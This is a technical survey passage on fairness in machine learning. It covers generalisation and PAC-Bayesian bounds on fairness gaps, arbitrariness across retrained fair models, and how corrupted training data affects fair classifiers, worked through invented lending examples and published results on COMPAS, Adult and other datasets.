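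For the bank with 9,500 and 500 records, β is 0.0021, and the inequality limits the standard deviation of the gap to 10.5 points, while the true figure is 2.3. The limit is too high because it treats every record as if replacing it had the largest possible effect, whereas replacing one member of group A with another moves the gap by only about 1/9,500. Counting each record's effect on its own group's average gives the true figure of 2.3 points. The theorem is right that small groups matter, but here it overstates the effect of imbalance by a factor of about 4.5.

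The information term is harder to keep small. With these group sizes, the bound is 0.148 · √I(W; V), so it guarantees a difference below 5 points only if the mutual information is below 0.11 nats, about a sixth of a bit. Even a very stable algorithm can exceed this limit. For example, the average of N continuous measurements moves very little when one of them changes, but its exact value has infinite mutual information with the data.

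A refined version of the bound avoids this problem. It starts with N pairs of records and uses a coin flip to decide which record of each pair goes into training. The information term then measures how well an observer could guess the coin flips. The version used in the experiments measures only how much the difference between two measured gaps reveals about a single coin flip, so its information term can't exceed one bit. It followed the observed differences closely on COMPAS and Adult. However, estimating it takes many training runs on data with known splits, and a bank with that much data could measure the gap on held-out records directly. The bound also describes an average over training sets, so it doesn't certify any one model.

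Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, distinguish limiting what a model reveals about the group memberships in its training data from ensuring that the measured parity gap holds in the population. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because the measured gap depends on people's features as well as their groups. For the gap to carry over, the model's information about both features and groups must grow more slowly than the number of records, and no group may shrink to a negligible share.

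They also cover training that reuses the same data. If the bank checks the gap after each round and then picks the best version, the information from all the rounds adds up. In a square-root bound like the one above, 20 equally informative rounds raise the limit by a factor of about 4.5. Tuning the penalty weight μ on the training gap has the same effect.

### Certificates for a single model

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to the model the bank has. The bank chooses a distribution π over possible models before it sees the data, and training produces a new distribution ρ. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) bounds the absolute difference between two groups' average losses. With a suitable loss, the bound covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

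Their starting point is a bound that Luca Oneto and colleagues proved for equal opportunity in 2020. In its general form, with probability at least 1 − p,

true gap ≤ training gap + Σ_g √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n_g/p)) / (2n_g) )

KL(ρ‖π) measures how far training has moved the distribution. Even with no movement, the added terms come to 10.8 points for the bank at 95 per cent confidence, and the 500 people in group B account for 8.7 of them. Bastian and colleagues replace the square roots with a tighter inequality that helps most when approval rates are close to 0 or 1. For example, if a model approves nobody in group B's training records, the upper limit on its true approval rate for that group falls from 8.7 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

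These bounds cover a stochastic classifier, which draws a model at random from ρ for each decision. Such a classifier can look fair even if none of its models is fair. Suppose one model approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin flip gives both groups an approval rate of 50 per cent.

The researchers therefore also derive a bound for a deterministic classifier that takes a weighted vote. Let r be the average rejection rate of the randomly drawn models. Let a be the share of models that reject the people the vote approves, on average, and b the share that reject the people it rejects. The vote's own rejection rate is then

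(r − a)/(b − a)

With r = 0.38, a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the vote's rejection rate is 0.4. In practice a and b are unknown, but the voting weights limit them. Suppose each random draw picks one of the voting classifiers with a probability equal to its weight. If one classifier has 90 per cent of the weight, then a is at most 0.1 and b is at least 0.9, so when r is 0.4, the vote's rejection rate is between 33 and 44 per cent. If the most even split of the weights is 60 to 40, the range is 0 to 67 per cent. More data doesn't narrow these ranges, so the certificate is useful only if a few classifiers dominate the vote.

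The learning algorithm minimises the bounds themselves:

(1 − q) · (bound on the error) + q · (bound on the gap)

where q, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fairness. For each batch, it calculates the error, the gap and their bounds, then adjusts ρ by a gradient step. This produces the stochastic classifier. To get a deterministic one, it then sets the smallest voting weights to zero, shifts weight towards the largest and scales all of them up, continuing each step for as long as the bound improves.

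Bastian and colleagues tested the method with simple classifiers that each compare one feature with a threshold. For each type of classifier, they reported the settings with the best fairness bound, averaged over five seeds. The table shows some of the demographic parity results, with errors in per cent and gaps in percentage points. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, and the task is to predict who makes fewer than ten medical visits.

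| Data and group attribute | Classifier | Test error | Bound on the gap | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Deterministic | 20.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Adult, sex | Stochastic | 42.6 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | Deterministic | 36.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | Stochastic | 49.4 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| MEPS, race | Deterministic | 15.1 | 38.9 | 6.3 |
| MEPS, race | Stochastic | 45.3 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

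The bound is fairly tight on Adult, which has nearly 49,000 records, but too loose to be informative for the deterministic classifier on MEPS. The stochastic classifiers have small gaps largely because they are close to guessing. On COMPAS, the error is 49 per cent, about the same as a coin flip, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Selecting for the best fairness bound favours such near-random classifiers.

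For German credit with sex as the attribute, the paper's table lists the older bound at 9.9 points and the new one at 27.8, although the text describes the new one as tighter. The labels are probably swapped, because the older formula can't give a bound below about 16 points with so few records.

This kind of certificate doesn't require a stable learning algorithm. Two training samples could produce very different models, each with a valid bound on its gap.

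### Fairness as stability when the group mix changes

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* defines a predictor as fair if its overall behaviour stays the same when the proportions of the groups change. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 80 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share m of the population, the overall positive rate is

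0.8 · (1 − m) + 0.4 · m = 0.8 − 0.4m

As m goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This drop of 0.4 equals the demographic parity gap, so the overall rate is constant only if the model satisfies demographic parity. Equal opportunity works the same way, except that the mix changes only among people whose true label is positive.

This definition of stability applies to a fixed predictor, not to retraining. A rule that approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B never changes when the training data does, but it is as unstable as possible under this definition. The definition doesn't cover sampling error either. If only the mix of groups changes, each group's approval rate stays the same, and so does the gap between them.

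The researchers' training method keeps the overall rate close to a chosen target across a range of mixes. It trains 30 logistic regressions on data reweighted to different mixes, then finds the best weighted average of them that meets the limit. If the mix is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square distance from the target is at most 1 point, the demographic parity gap is at most about 3.5 points, plus sampling errors that shrink with more data.

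When trained on US census data from California and applied to 11 other states, the method kept the overall positive rate closer to the target than the competing methods did in every state. The rate still varied somewhat between states because they differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult dataset, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors under a strict demographic parity limit.

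## Do fairness interventions make decisions about individuals more arbitrary?

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* that several fairness interventions make individual decisions depend more on chance differences in training. After the intervention, models that differed only in the random seed had similar accuracy and fairness but gave many people conflicting predictions. The size of the effect is unclear. Part of it comes from how they measured disagreement, and part may come from interventions that make random decisions by design. Some other studies of fair models have found high agreement.

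Equally good models often give the same person different predictions, even without a fairness intervention. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that, in the COMPAS data, 44 per cent of people get conflicting predictions from equally good linear models and 69 per cent from equally good decision trees. This is called predictive multiplicity, and the question is whether fairness interventions increase it.

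### Ten seeds, before and after

Long and colleagues used the HSLS, ENEM and Adult data sets. HSLS follows US high-school students and has 14,509 records; the task is to predict whether a student's ninth-grade marks are above the median. The ENEM data come from the Brazilian college entrance exam, with a similar task and a sample of 50,000 candidates. The group attribute was race for HSLS and ENEM, and sex for Adult.

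They trained random forests, gradient boosting and logistic regression on each data set, with ten random seeds for each type of model and the same training data throughout. They then applied fairness interventions to these baseline models.

| Intervention | How it works | Random by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Retrains the model many times with different costs for errors, then mixes the results | Yes |
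| Rejection | Near the threshold, approves the disadvantaged group and rejects the advantaged one | No |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Changes some predictions with calculated probabilities | Yes |
| Leveraging | Sets a separate threshold for each group | No |
| Fair Projection | Finds the fair model closest to the original one | No |

They measured unfairness by averaging the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Their main measure of arbitrariness was the standard deviation of the ten models' scores for one person, called the score spread below. They also defined ambiguity as the share of people who get conflicting labels from at least two models.

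On ENEM, the interventions did well by the usual measures, cutting the fairness gap from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 per cent. But with Reduction and Rejection, the spread of scores fell for about half the people and rose sharply for the rest. Leveraging did much better, producing models that agreed on 90 per cent of cases. In a student performance task with random forests, about half the students got consistent predictions after the intervention, but for 20 per cent the prediction was close to a coin flip.

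An earlier version of the paper, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), compared two sets of Reduction models on HSLS, one much fairer than the other. The two sets had nearly the same score spread, and both were far above the baseline. This suggests that much of the increase in spread comes from applying Reduction at all, rather than from how fair it makes the models.

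### Problems with the score spread

The fair models' scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the baseline models' scores clustered around the middle. This difference alone changes the score spread, as these invented scores for one person show.

| Scores from ten models | Score spread | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.48, five of 0.52 | 0.02 | 5 approve, 5 reject |
| Five of 0, five of 1 | 0.53 | 5 approve, 5 reject |
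| Nine of 1, one of 0.53 | 0.15 | 10 approve |
| Nine of 1, one of 0 | 0.32 | 9 approve, 1 reject |

The decisions in the first two rows are equally arbitrary, but the spread is 25 times as large in the second. An intervention that only pushed scores towards 0 and 1 would therefore seem to make decisions more arbitrary even if they were just as arbitrary before.

Long and colleagues checked for this by converting the baseline scores to 0 or 1 before calculating the spread. For Rejection at a setting that left the fairness gap at 0.26, the converted baseline had largely the same spread as the fair models, so the conversion explained most of the apparent rise. Elsewhere, it didn't explain all of the rise. Among people with a noticeable spread before or after the intervention, the largest group had none before and a median spread of about 0.15 afterwards. The researchers conclude that the intervention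 itself adds significant arbitrariness.

That conclusion is probably right, but the 0.15 figure doesn't show how many decisions changed. In the third row of the table, the spread is 0.15 and all ten models approve. Ambiguity, or the probability that two models disagree, would be a better measure because it depends only on the labels.

### Randomness from the intervention itself

Suppose an equalised odds post-processor rejects each approved applicant in one group with a probability of 20 per cent. If the bank runs it twice, each of these applicants has a 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent chance of getting two different decisions, even though the training data and the trained model are the same.

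Reduction also produces a randomised classifier, but the spread of scores across seeds may not reflect that randomness. If a person's score is 0.6 under every seed, the spread is zero. But if a bank used that score as the probability of approval, two independent draws would still give the person different decisions 48 per cent of the time.

The choice of baseline matters too. The software that Long and colleagues used adds a ridge term to logistic regression by default, so ten seeds should give almost the same model. Gradient boosting also uses very little randomness by default. Yet the fair versions of both models had a larger spread than their baselines. If the data were identical in every run, nearly all of that spread must have come from the fairness step. Random forests vary with the seed, and these had only ten trees each, so they varied more than a typical forest would.

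An experiment could separate these sources by running each intervention several times on one fixed baseline model and comparing the variation in the results with the variation across baseline models. The published results don't include this comparison. An applicant can lose a loan because of randomness in the intervention, but that randomness isn't evidence that the fair model depends more on its training data.

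The experiments also don't include a fairness penalty with a fixed weight μ. With a convex penalty and a ridge term, the seed would again make no difference. Long and colleagues suggest studying such deterministic training in future work.

### How a fairness limit can create ties

Long and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that approves everyone whose feature x is above a threshold. Without a fairness limit, a threshold of 0 has lower error than any other, but its fairness gap is 0.15. A limit of 0.1 rules out that threshold, and two others, one on each side of 0, then tie for the lowest error. These two are equally fair but approve different sets of people.

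The same thing can happen when a bank sorts past borrowers into four score bands. The numbers here are invented.

| Score band | Group A | Group B | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| High | 40 | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| Low | 20 | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Lowest | 20 | 20 | 4 | 36 |

The bank can approve the highest band only (strict), the top two (middle) or the top three (lenient). An error is a rejected borrower who would repay or an approved one who would default. The last two columns show what happens if one record in the low band has the opposite label.

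| Policy | Approval rates, A and B | Errors | If one more had repaid | If one more had defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20%, 20% | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Middle | 60%, 40% | 56 | 57 | 55 |
| Lenient | 80%, 80% | 68 | 67 | 69 |

Without a fairness limit, the middle policy makes 12 fewer errors than the next best policy. Changing one label can narrow that lead by at most 2, so at least six labels would have to change before another policy matched it. If the bank limits the approval gap to 10 percentage points, the middle policy is no longer allowed, and the strict and lenient policies tie. The random seed could then determine which one is chosen. They make different decisions for everyone in the two middle bands, 120 of the 200 people.

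A tie also makes the learner sensitive to its data. If one more person in the low band had repaid, the lenient policy would win, and if one more had defaulted, the strict policy would. A single record can therefore reverse the decision for 60 per cent of applicants. If the policies are exactly tied in the population, two large random samples will favour different policies about half the time, and adding more data won't change that. If one policy is slightly better in the population, a large enough sample will usually favour it.

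This example also fits the finding that stricter fairness made little difference. Any limit below 20 points leaves the same two policies, so a limit of 15 points creates as much arbitrariness as a limit of zero. A penalty of more than 0.6 errors per point of the approval gap has the same effect, because the strict and lenient policies again tie for first.

Huang and Vishnoi's stability theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the set of permitted models to be convex, and the bank's limit permits the strict and lenient policies but not the middle one. Replacing the approval gap with a convex substitute and adding a ridge term avoids such ties.

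A test with different seeds can miss this sensitivity, so agreement between seeds is weak evidence of stability to changes in the data. With one more repayment, the lenient policy leads by two errors, and a learner that finds the best policy would choose it under every seed. Replacing two records could still make the strict policy win.

### How far can fair models disagree?

Long and colleagues also prove that fairness doesn't prevent extreme disagreement. Their proposition concerns models that are equally accurate in every group, a requirement called overall accuracy equality. In the earlier version of the paper, m such models with an error rate of at most ε can disagree on as many as

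min(100%, m·ε)

of the cases. The proof gives each model a different set of mistakes. Suppose each group has 100 people and each model is wrong about 10 of them. With five models, the mistakes can cover 50 people in each group, and all 50 get conflicting predictions. With ten models, the mistakes can cover everyone.

The published version makes a narrower claim, that complete disagreement is possible for some data sets when m is greater than 1/ε, and adds a similar result for demographic parity. One reason for the change is that the group sizes limit when accuracy can be exactly equal. With groups of 9,501 and 500, for example, the error rates can be equal only if both are zero or both are 100 per cent.

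The proposition doesn't show that fairness increases disagreement, because the limit of m·ε is the same without a fairness requirement. Two models can only disagree on a person if one of them is wrong. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives the ordinary case, in which the best model has a loss of 10 per cent and other models of similar accuracy could disagree with it on up to 20 per cent of the data. (A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest possible.)

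In one sense, a fairness limit can't increase the largest disagreement between the models a bank would accept. If the bank accepts every model with at most a certain error rate, adding a fairness limit can remove models from that set but can't add any. In the lending example, a bank willing to accept 68 errors could already choose the strict or the lenient policy without a fairness limit.

Average disagreement can rise, though. If the bank picks one of the three policies at random, two picks differ on 27 per cent of people on average. Without the middle policy, they differ on 30 per cent. The increase is much larger for a bank that always takes the most accurate policy available. Its disagreement rises from zero to 30 per cent, because the fairness limit has removed the only policy that was clearly the most accurate.

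Lower accuracy alone explains little of the effect on ENEM. If a share w of the models is wrong about a person, two random models disagree about that person with probability 2w(1 − w). For a large set of models with average error e, average disagreement is highest when the mistakes are spread evenly across people, at 2e(1 − e). A fall in accuracy from 67 to 66 per cent raises this maximum only from 44.2 to 44.9 per cent. The fair models must therefore have been wrong about the same people less often than the baseline models were.

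### Studies that found more agreement

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They built a data set of about 17,500 releases and trained simple scoring models with whole-number weights. They then searched the near-optimal models for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Monotonicity constraints ensured that progress in rehabilitation never raised a prisoner's risk score.

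The resulting models had similar accuracy and similarly small group differences, and they all agreed on nearly 70 per cent of cases. Agreement was well above the theoretical minimum, for which Singh and Castillo prove a tight bound. They suggest that the small group differences and the monotonicity constraints may have increased agreement.

This shows that fair models don't have to disagree as much as the worst case allows, but not that fairness increased agreement. The monotonicity constraints could have done that alone, since they rule out, for instance, any model that treats more education as a sign of higher risk. And as measured by ambiguity, at least one model still disagreed in about 30 per cent of cases.

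*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern, as Long and colleagues did. Multiplicity was higher when Ganesh and colleagues adjusted the decision thresholds to equalise accuracy between groups. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the constraint and on how researchers find the competing models.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looks at first like strong evidence that a fairness intervention can be stable. It studies early-warning systems, which predict which students will complete their programmes so that colleges can offer support to the others. The paper tested six post-processing methods on records from an Ontario college, and ran one of them, Bias Mitigation, with 20 random seeds on a test set of 42,138 students.

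| Group attribute | Predictions changed by the method | Variation across 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 86 (87 in one run) | False positive rate varied by 0.005 in the smallest group |
| Gender | 0 | None |
| Residency | 706 | None |

But the test left little room for variation. The seed affected only a small auxiliary model that the method uses to find biased predictions, while the main model, which made the original predictions, stayed fixed. Bias Mitigation also changed very few predictions. Even if two seeds had led it to change the residency results of entirely different students, the two runs would have differed on only 1,412 students, or 3.4 per cent. Long and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the main model with each seed before applying the intervention.

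The stable result wasn't fair either. Bias Mitigation treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, which for residency meant international students. The system already predicted success for 91.6 per cent of them, compared with 75.6 per cent of domestic students, and the method raised the international figure to 95.6 per cent under every seed. When McConvey and colleagues instead defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of positive predictions, the method changed no residency predictions. The choice of definition therefore affected 706 students, while the seed had no measurable effect on the residency results.

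A rule based on group size could also be very sensitive to small changes in the data. The test set had 20,830 women and 21,266 men, plus 42 students in a third category. Without the third category, the method would have treated women as disadvantaged, but with slightly more women than men in the sample, it would have treated men as disadvantaged instead. Running the method with twenty seeds on the same data can't reveal this problem.

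Some arbitrariness remains even without retraining. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model and data fixed and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. A faster setting changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and only about half of the affected people were the same on both. All of the changed decisions were near the threshold. They made up about 0.02 per cent of decisions, a far smaller share than the 20 per cent of students whose predictions were close to a coin flip.

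### Averaging many fair models

Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several fair models trained with different seeds. Suppose a bank trains 2m models independently on the same data and averages them in two ensembles of m models each. For any one person, the probability that the two average scores differ by at least ν is at most

4 · exp(−ν²m/2)

The bound falls exponentially as m grows, but it is high for small ensembles. With 30 models per ensemble, it limits the chance of a difference of 0.5 or more to 9 per cent. For a difference of 0.1 or more, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take about 880 models per ensemble.

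In practice, far fewer models were enough to steady the scores. Long and colleagues averaged up to 30 Reduction models based on random forests in each ensemble and compared ten ensembles of each size. For the people whose scores varied most, the spread fell to the baseline level with 30 models on ENEM and 17 on HSLS. This fits the usual rule that averaging m independent scores divides their standard deviation by √m, which turns a spread of 0.5 into 0.09 with 30 models and 0.12 with 17. The ensembles remained fair, with average gaps of 0.06 on one data set and 0.04 on the other.

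However, this comparison uses a single forest as the baseline. Averaging 30 baseline forests would also have cut their spread by a factor of about 5.5, so the fair models would still have been less stable than ordinary ensembles of the same size.

Steadier scores also don't guarantee steadier decisions. The table shows what happens if 30 fair models each vote to approve or reject, and the ensemble approves when at least half vote to approve.

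| Share of models that approve the person | Chance that two single models disagree | Chance that two ensembles disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 48% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% |

Averaging works well when most models agree about a person, but when they are evenly split, the average score is close to the 0.5 threshold and the decision is still arbitrary.

A further theorem by Long and colleagues covers decisions, but only if few people have an average score close to the threshold. If the chance of a score within δ of 0.5 is below θ, two ensembles agree on all n people with probability at least

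1 − n · (4 · exp(−2δ²m) + 2θ)

For 1,000 people, the theorem gives no guarantee unless θ is below 0.0005, or one person in 2,000, so it provides little assurance for the people who receive the most arbitrary decisions.

An ensemble of fair models can also be unfair. Suppose groups A and B have three people each, and three models each approve two people from each group. The models all approve the same two people in group B, but each leaves out a different person in group A, so everyone in A gets two votes out of three. A majority vote then approves all of group A but only two-thirds of group B. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that ensembles stay fair, although theirs did.

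Training many models can also be impractical. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose models for assessing video interviews are too complex to train in large numbers. They note that models trained on the same data share whatever is arbitrary about that data. Meyer and colleagues add that an ensemble can hide the different predictions of equally good models, which makes its decisions harder to challenge.

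Singh and Castillo propose a simpler rule for prisons, in which each prisoner gets the lowest risk level that any of the near-optimal models assigns. The equivalent for the bank would be to approve anyone whom at least one of its models approves. With the strict and lenient policies above, the bank would always follow the lenient one, regardless of the seed, and approve 160 of the 200 people, including 64 who would default.

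## Are fair learners easier to mislead with corrupted training data?

Deliberately corrupted training data can do more damage to a fair learner than to an ordinary one. A few false records can greatly change the measured approval rate of a small group, and a learner under a fairness constraint then changes real decisions in response. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the definition of fairness. A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the damage from less malicious errors, such as past lenders recording good borrowers from one group as defaulters.

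Most of the theory uses the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training record has an independent probability α of falling under an adversary's control. The adversary can replace those records with anything, including false features, groups and labels. It knows the learning algorithm, the true distribution and the rest of the data. With 10,000 records and α = 1 per cent, it controls about 100 of them. A guarantee against the worst possible replacements also holds for accidental errors of unknown kinds.

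Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose which records to replace, as it can in the harsher "nasty noise" model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) proves that if a learner that ignores contradictory examples copes with malicious noise at some rate, it can also cope with nasty noise at any rate below half of that.

### A hundred false records

Suppose group B has 500 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers, half of each group repay, and the features perfectly predict who will repay. An adversary controls 1 per cent of the records and turns them into fake group B records with the features of defaulters but the label "repaid". Group B now has 595 records, about 495 of them genuine.

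The false records don't change an ordinary learner's predictions. Among the group B records that look like defaulters, about 248 are genuine and 100 are false, so the best prediction for these records is still default, and the model makes no mistakes on genuine applicants.

A fair learner can't ignore the corrupted examples, because the perfect model fails all three fairness definitions on the corrupted data. It approves 50 per cent of group A but 42 per cent of group B, and its true positive rate is 100 per cent in group A but 71 per cent in group B. The table shows the most accurate way to satisfy each definition exactly on the corrupted data, if the learner may make some decisions at random. The last two columns describe genuine applicants.

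| Requirement | What the learner changes | Accuracy lost | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | Approves 14% of group B's defaulters | 0.4 points | 7 points in approval rates |
| Equal opportunity | Approves everyone in group B | 2.5 points | 0 in true positive rates |
| Equalised odds | Rejects 29% of group A's good borrowers | 13.7 points | 29 points in true positive rates |

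Requiring demographic parity creates a gap where there was none. Equal opportunity also holds for genuine applicants, but only because the bank now lends to every defaulter in group B. Equalised odds rules that out because it also requires the false positive rates to match, so the learner must make its predictions for the large group as bad as those for the small group appear to be.

A tolerance helps in some cases. If the bank allows a gap of 10 points in approval rates, the perfect model passes the demographic parity test, because its measured gap is 8.4 points. It still fails the other two tests by a wide margin.

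The false records have so much influence because group B is small. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove that corruption can change a fixed model's measured approval rate in a group by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

where r is the group's share of the population. With α = 1 per cent, this is 16.8 points for a 5 per cent group and 1.1 points for a 95 per cent group. The shift in the example is half the maximum because the approval rate started at 50 per cent.

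### Limits that apply to every learner

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) ask how well any learning algorithm could do against such an adversary. Their proofs use two populations that need different models, and an adversary who can make the training data from both look identical. A learner can't tell which population it faces, however much data it has, so it must choose a bad model for at least one of them with a probability of at least one half.

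For demographic parity, they show that there are cases in which the chosen model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at least α/(1 − α), and its gap exceeds the best model's by at least

α / (2r(1 − r)(1 − α))

as long as α is small compared with r. In the bank's case, this means 1 point of accuracy and 10.6 points of fairness. For equal opportunity, r(1 − r) becomes the share of the population who are in the smaller group and have positive labels. If that is 2.5 per cent, the extra gap is 20 points.

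Checking only accuracy can also miss the damage. In another construction, the learner returns a model that is as accurate as any available, but its demographic parity gap is 10 points wider than necessary.

These theorems apply to all learners, with or without a fairness constraint. They show that fairness is harder to protect than accuracy when a group is small, but not that a constraint makes a learner easier to mislead. The constructions are also rather special. In the one for demographic parity, the learner must choose between two models, and with the bank's numbers the better one already has a gap of 89 points. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a learner allowed to approve everyone can always be perfectly fair.

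They also prove that their limits are of the right order. If a learner minimises its error plus μ times the measured gap, then with enough data its objective exceeds the best possible value by at most

3α + 4μα / (r/3 + α)

The constants are large, though. For the bank, the second term is 1.5μ, which gives no guarantee because a gap can't exceed 1. The bound usefully limits the gap only when α is below about a ninth of the group's share, or 0.56 per cent for a 5 per cent group.

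### How randomised decisions limit the damage

An exact constraint can greatly reduce accuracy if the learner has few models to choose from. Suppose the bank can use only the perfect model or one that rejects everyone. The 100 false records rule out the perfect model, so the bank must reject everyone and loses 50 percentage points of accuracy.

Blum and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner replace a model's decision with a random one for a small share of people. The learner in the table does this to satisfy demographic parity. It uses the perfect model but approves a random 14 per cent of the people in group B whom the model would reject. The bank loses 0.4 points of accuracy instead of 50.

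They then work out, for each definition, the largest loss of accuracy an adversary can force compared with the best fair model for clean data. They assume unlimited data and at least one available model that is exactly fair on the clean data.

| Fairness definition | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α, and at most 2α/(1 − α) |
| Calibration | Proportional to α |
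| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalised odds | Does not shrink with α |
| Predictive parity | Does not shrink with α |

Calibration means that scores match outcomes, so 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Predictive parity means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group.

Under demographic parity, corrupting a fraction α of the training data lowers accuracy by only about α. Corruption can shift a smaller group's approval rate further, but correcting for that shift affects fewer people. If the group makes up a share r of the population, its approval rate can shift by about α/r, which changes decisions for about α of the whole population.

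This doesn't work for equal opportunity when the true positive rate is close to 100 per cent. To equalise the measured rates, the learner must either raise group B's by approving people who look like defaulters, which reduces accuracy by up to about r, or lower group A's by rejecting good borrowers, which reduces it by about α/r. The adversary does the most damage when the two losses are similar, at r = √α. If 1 per cent of the data is corrupted (α = 0.01) and group B is 10 per cent of the population (r = 0.1), a learner that could have been perfectly accurate loses at least 5 percentage points of accuracy.

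The result for equalised odds depends on one group being very small, with a share no larger than α. The adversary can then contradict every genuine record in that group, so no model can distinguish the group's good borrowers from its defaulters. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in the large group, so the model does no better than a coin flip there too.

Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems give an accuracy loss of order α, but the fairness gap can become very large when the group's share is about as small as α. Blum and colleagues instead describe this earlier work as showing that, without randomisation, the accuracy loss doesn't shrink with α even for demographic parity. The two papers also measure different things. Blum and colleagues require fairness on the corrupted data and guarantee accuracy on clean data, so their learner can still be unfair to genuine applicants, as in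 the example where the learner's true gap is 7 points.

Randomisation also helps learners with no fairness constraint. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that it halves the lowest error such a learner can guarantee under malicious noise, which is α/(1 − α) without randomisation. So demographic parity is as robust as ordinary learning only in the sense that both losses are proportional to α. Some forms of fairness, however, go together with robustness. The paper also shows that when an adversary corrupts only the labels, learning with the lowest possible error is equivalent to achieving multiaccuracy, a fairness notion that requires predictions to be right on average within each of many overlapping subgroups.

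For applicants, random decisions bring back the arbitrariness of the previous section.

### Experiments on COMPAS and Adult

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, compared fair and unconstrained logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group attribute, and on Adult, with sex. The fair models had to satisfy equalised odds on the training data. Some had to satisfy it to within 10 points or 1 point, using the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and others had to satisfy it exactly, using the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

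An adversary added records equal to 10 per cent of the clean training data. The weaker adversary could only choose which real records to add, while the stronger one could also change their labels. Each table cell gives the accuracy on clean test data in per cent, then the equalised odds gap in points. For corrupted data, both figures are the worst from the attacks tested, averaged over 100 runs for COMPAS and 50 for Adult.

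| Training data | No constraint | Limit of 10 points | Limit of 1 point | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, clean | 93.7, 21 | 94.0, 11 | 93.5, 6 | 87.4, 7 |
| COMPAS, chosen records | 87.6, 26 | 80.6, 29 | 73.1, 37 | 70.8, 53 |
| COMPAS, chosen records and labels | 84.8, 28 | 76.3, 28 | 71.0, 39 | 68.3, 55 |
| Adult, clean | 94.3, 7 | 94.3, 7 | 93.8, 4 | 92.7, 3 |
| Adult, chosen records | 94.0, 6 | 92.3, 6 | 91.7, 12 | 89.3, 19 |
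| Adult, chosen records and labels | 89.3, 6 | 85.5, 18 | 80.9, 23 | 81.1, 34 |

On COMPAS, an attack that added selected real records to the training data cut accuracy by 6 points for the unconstrained model and 20 points for the model with a 1-point fairness limit. The constrained model also became less fair than the unconstrained one, with a gap of 37 points compared with 26. Stricter limits generally led to greater damage. On Adult, the stronger attack left the models with the strictest limits no more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the most common label.

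The fair models faced several attacks and the unconstrained model only one, which makes the fair models' worst results look somewhat worse by comparison. But the pattern remains when every model faces the attack designed for the unconstrained model. When that attack could only choose records, it reduced the accuracy of the model with a 1-point limit by 15.5 points on COMPAS, still far more than 6.

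The mechanism was much the same as in the bank example. The most effective attack placed most of its records in the smallest combination of group and label. The unconstrained model effectively ignored these added records, getting almost none of them right. The model with a 1-point limit got about 20 per cent of them right, rising to almost 40 per cent when the adversary added twice as many, and its accuracy on the clean training records fell. Most of the fair models' loss of accuracy was in the majority group.

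The size of the effect on COMPAS is partly due to how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed the 40 per cent of records that were hardest to predict, which raised accuracy from about 67 to 94 per cent, and then let the adversary use the removed records. Removing these records also cut the smallest combination of group and label from about 17 to 7 per cent of the data, which made it easier to distort. On Adult, where they removed only 10 per cent of the records, the weaker attack did much less harm.

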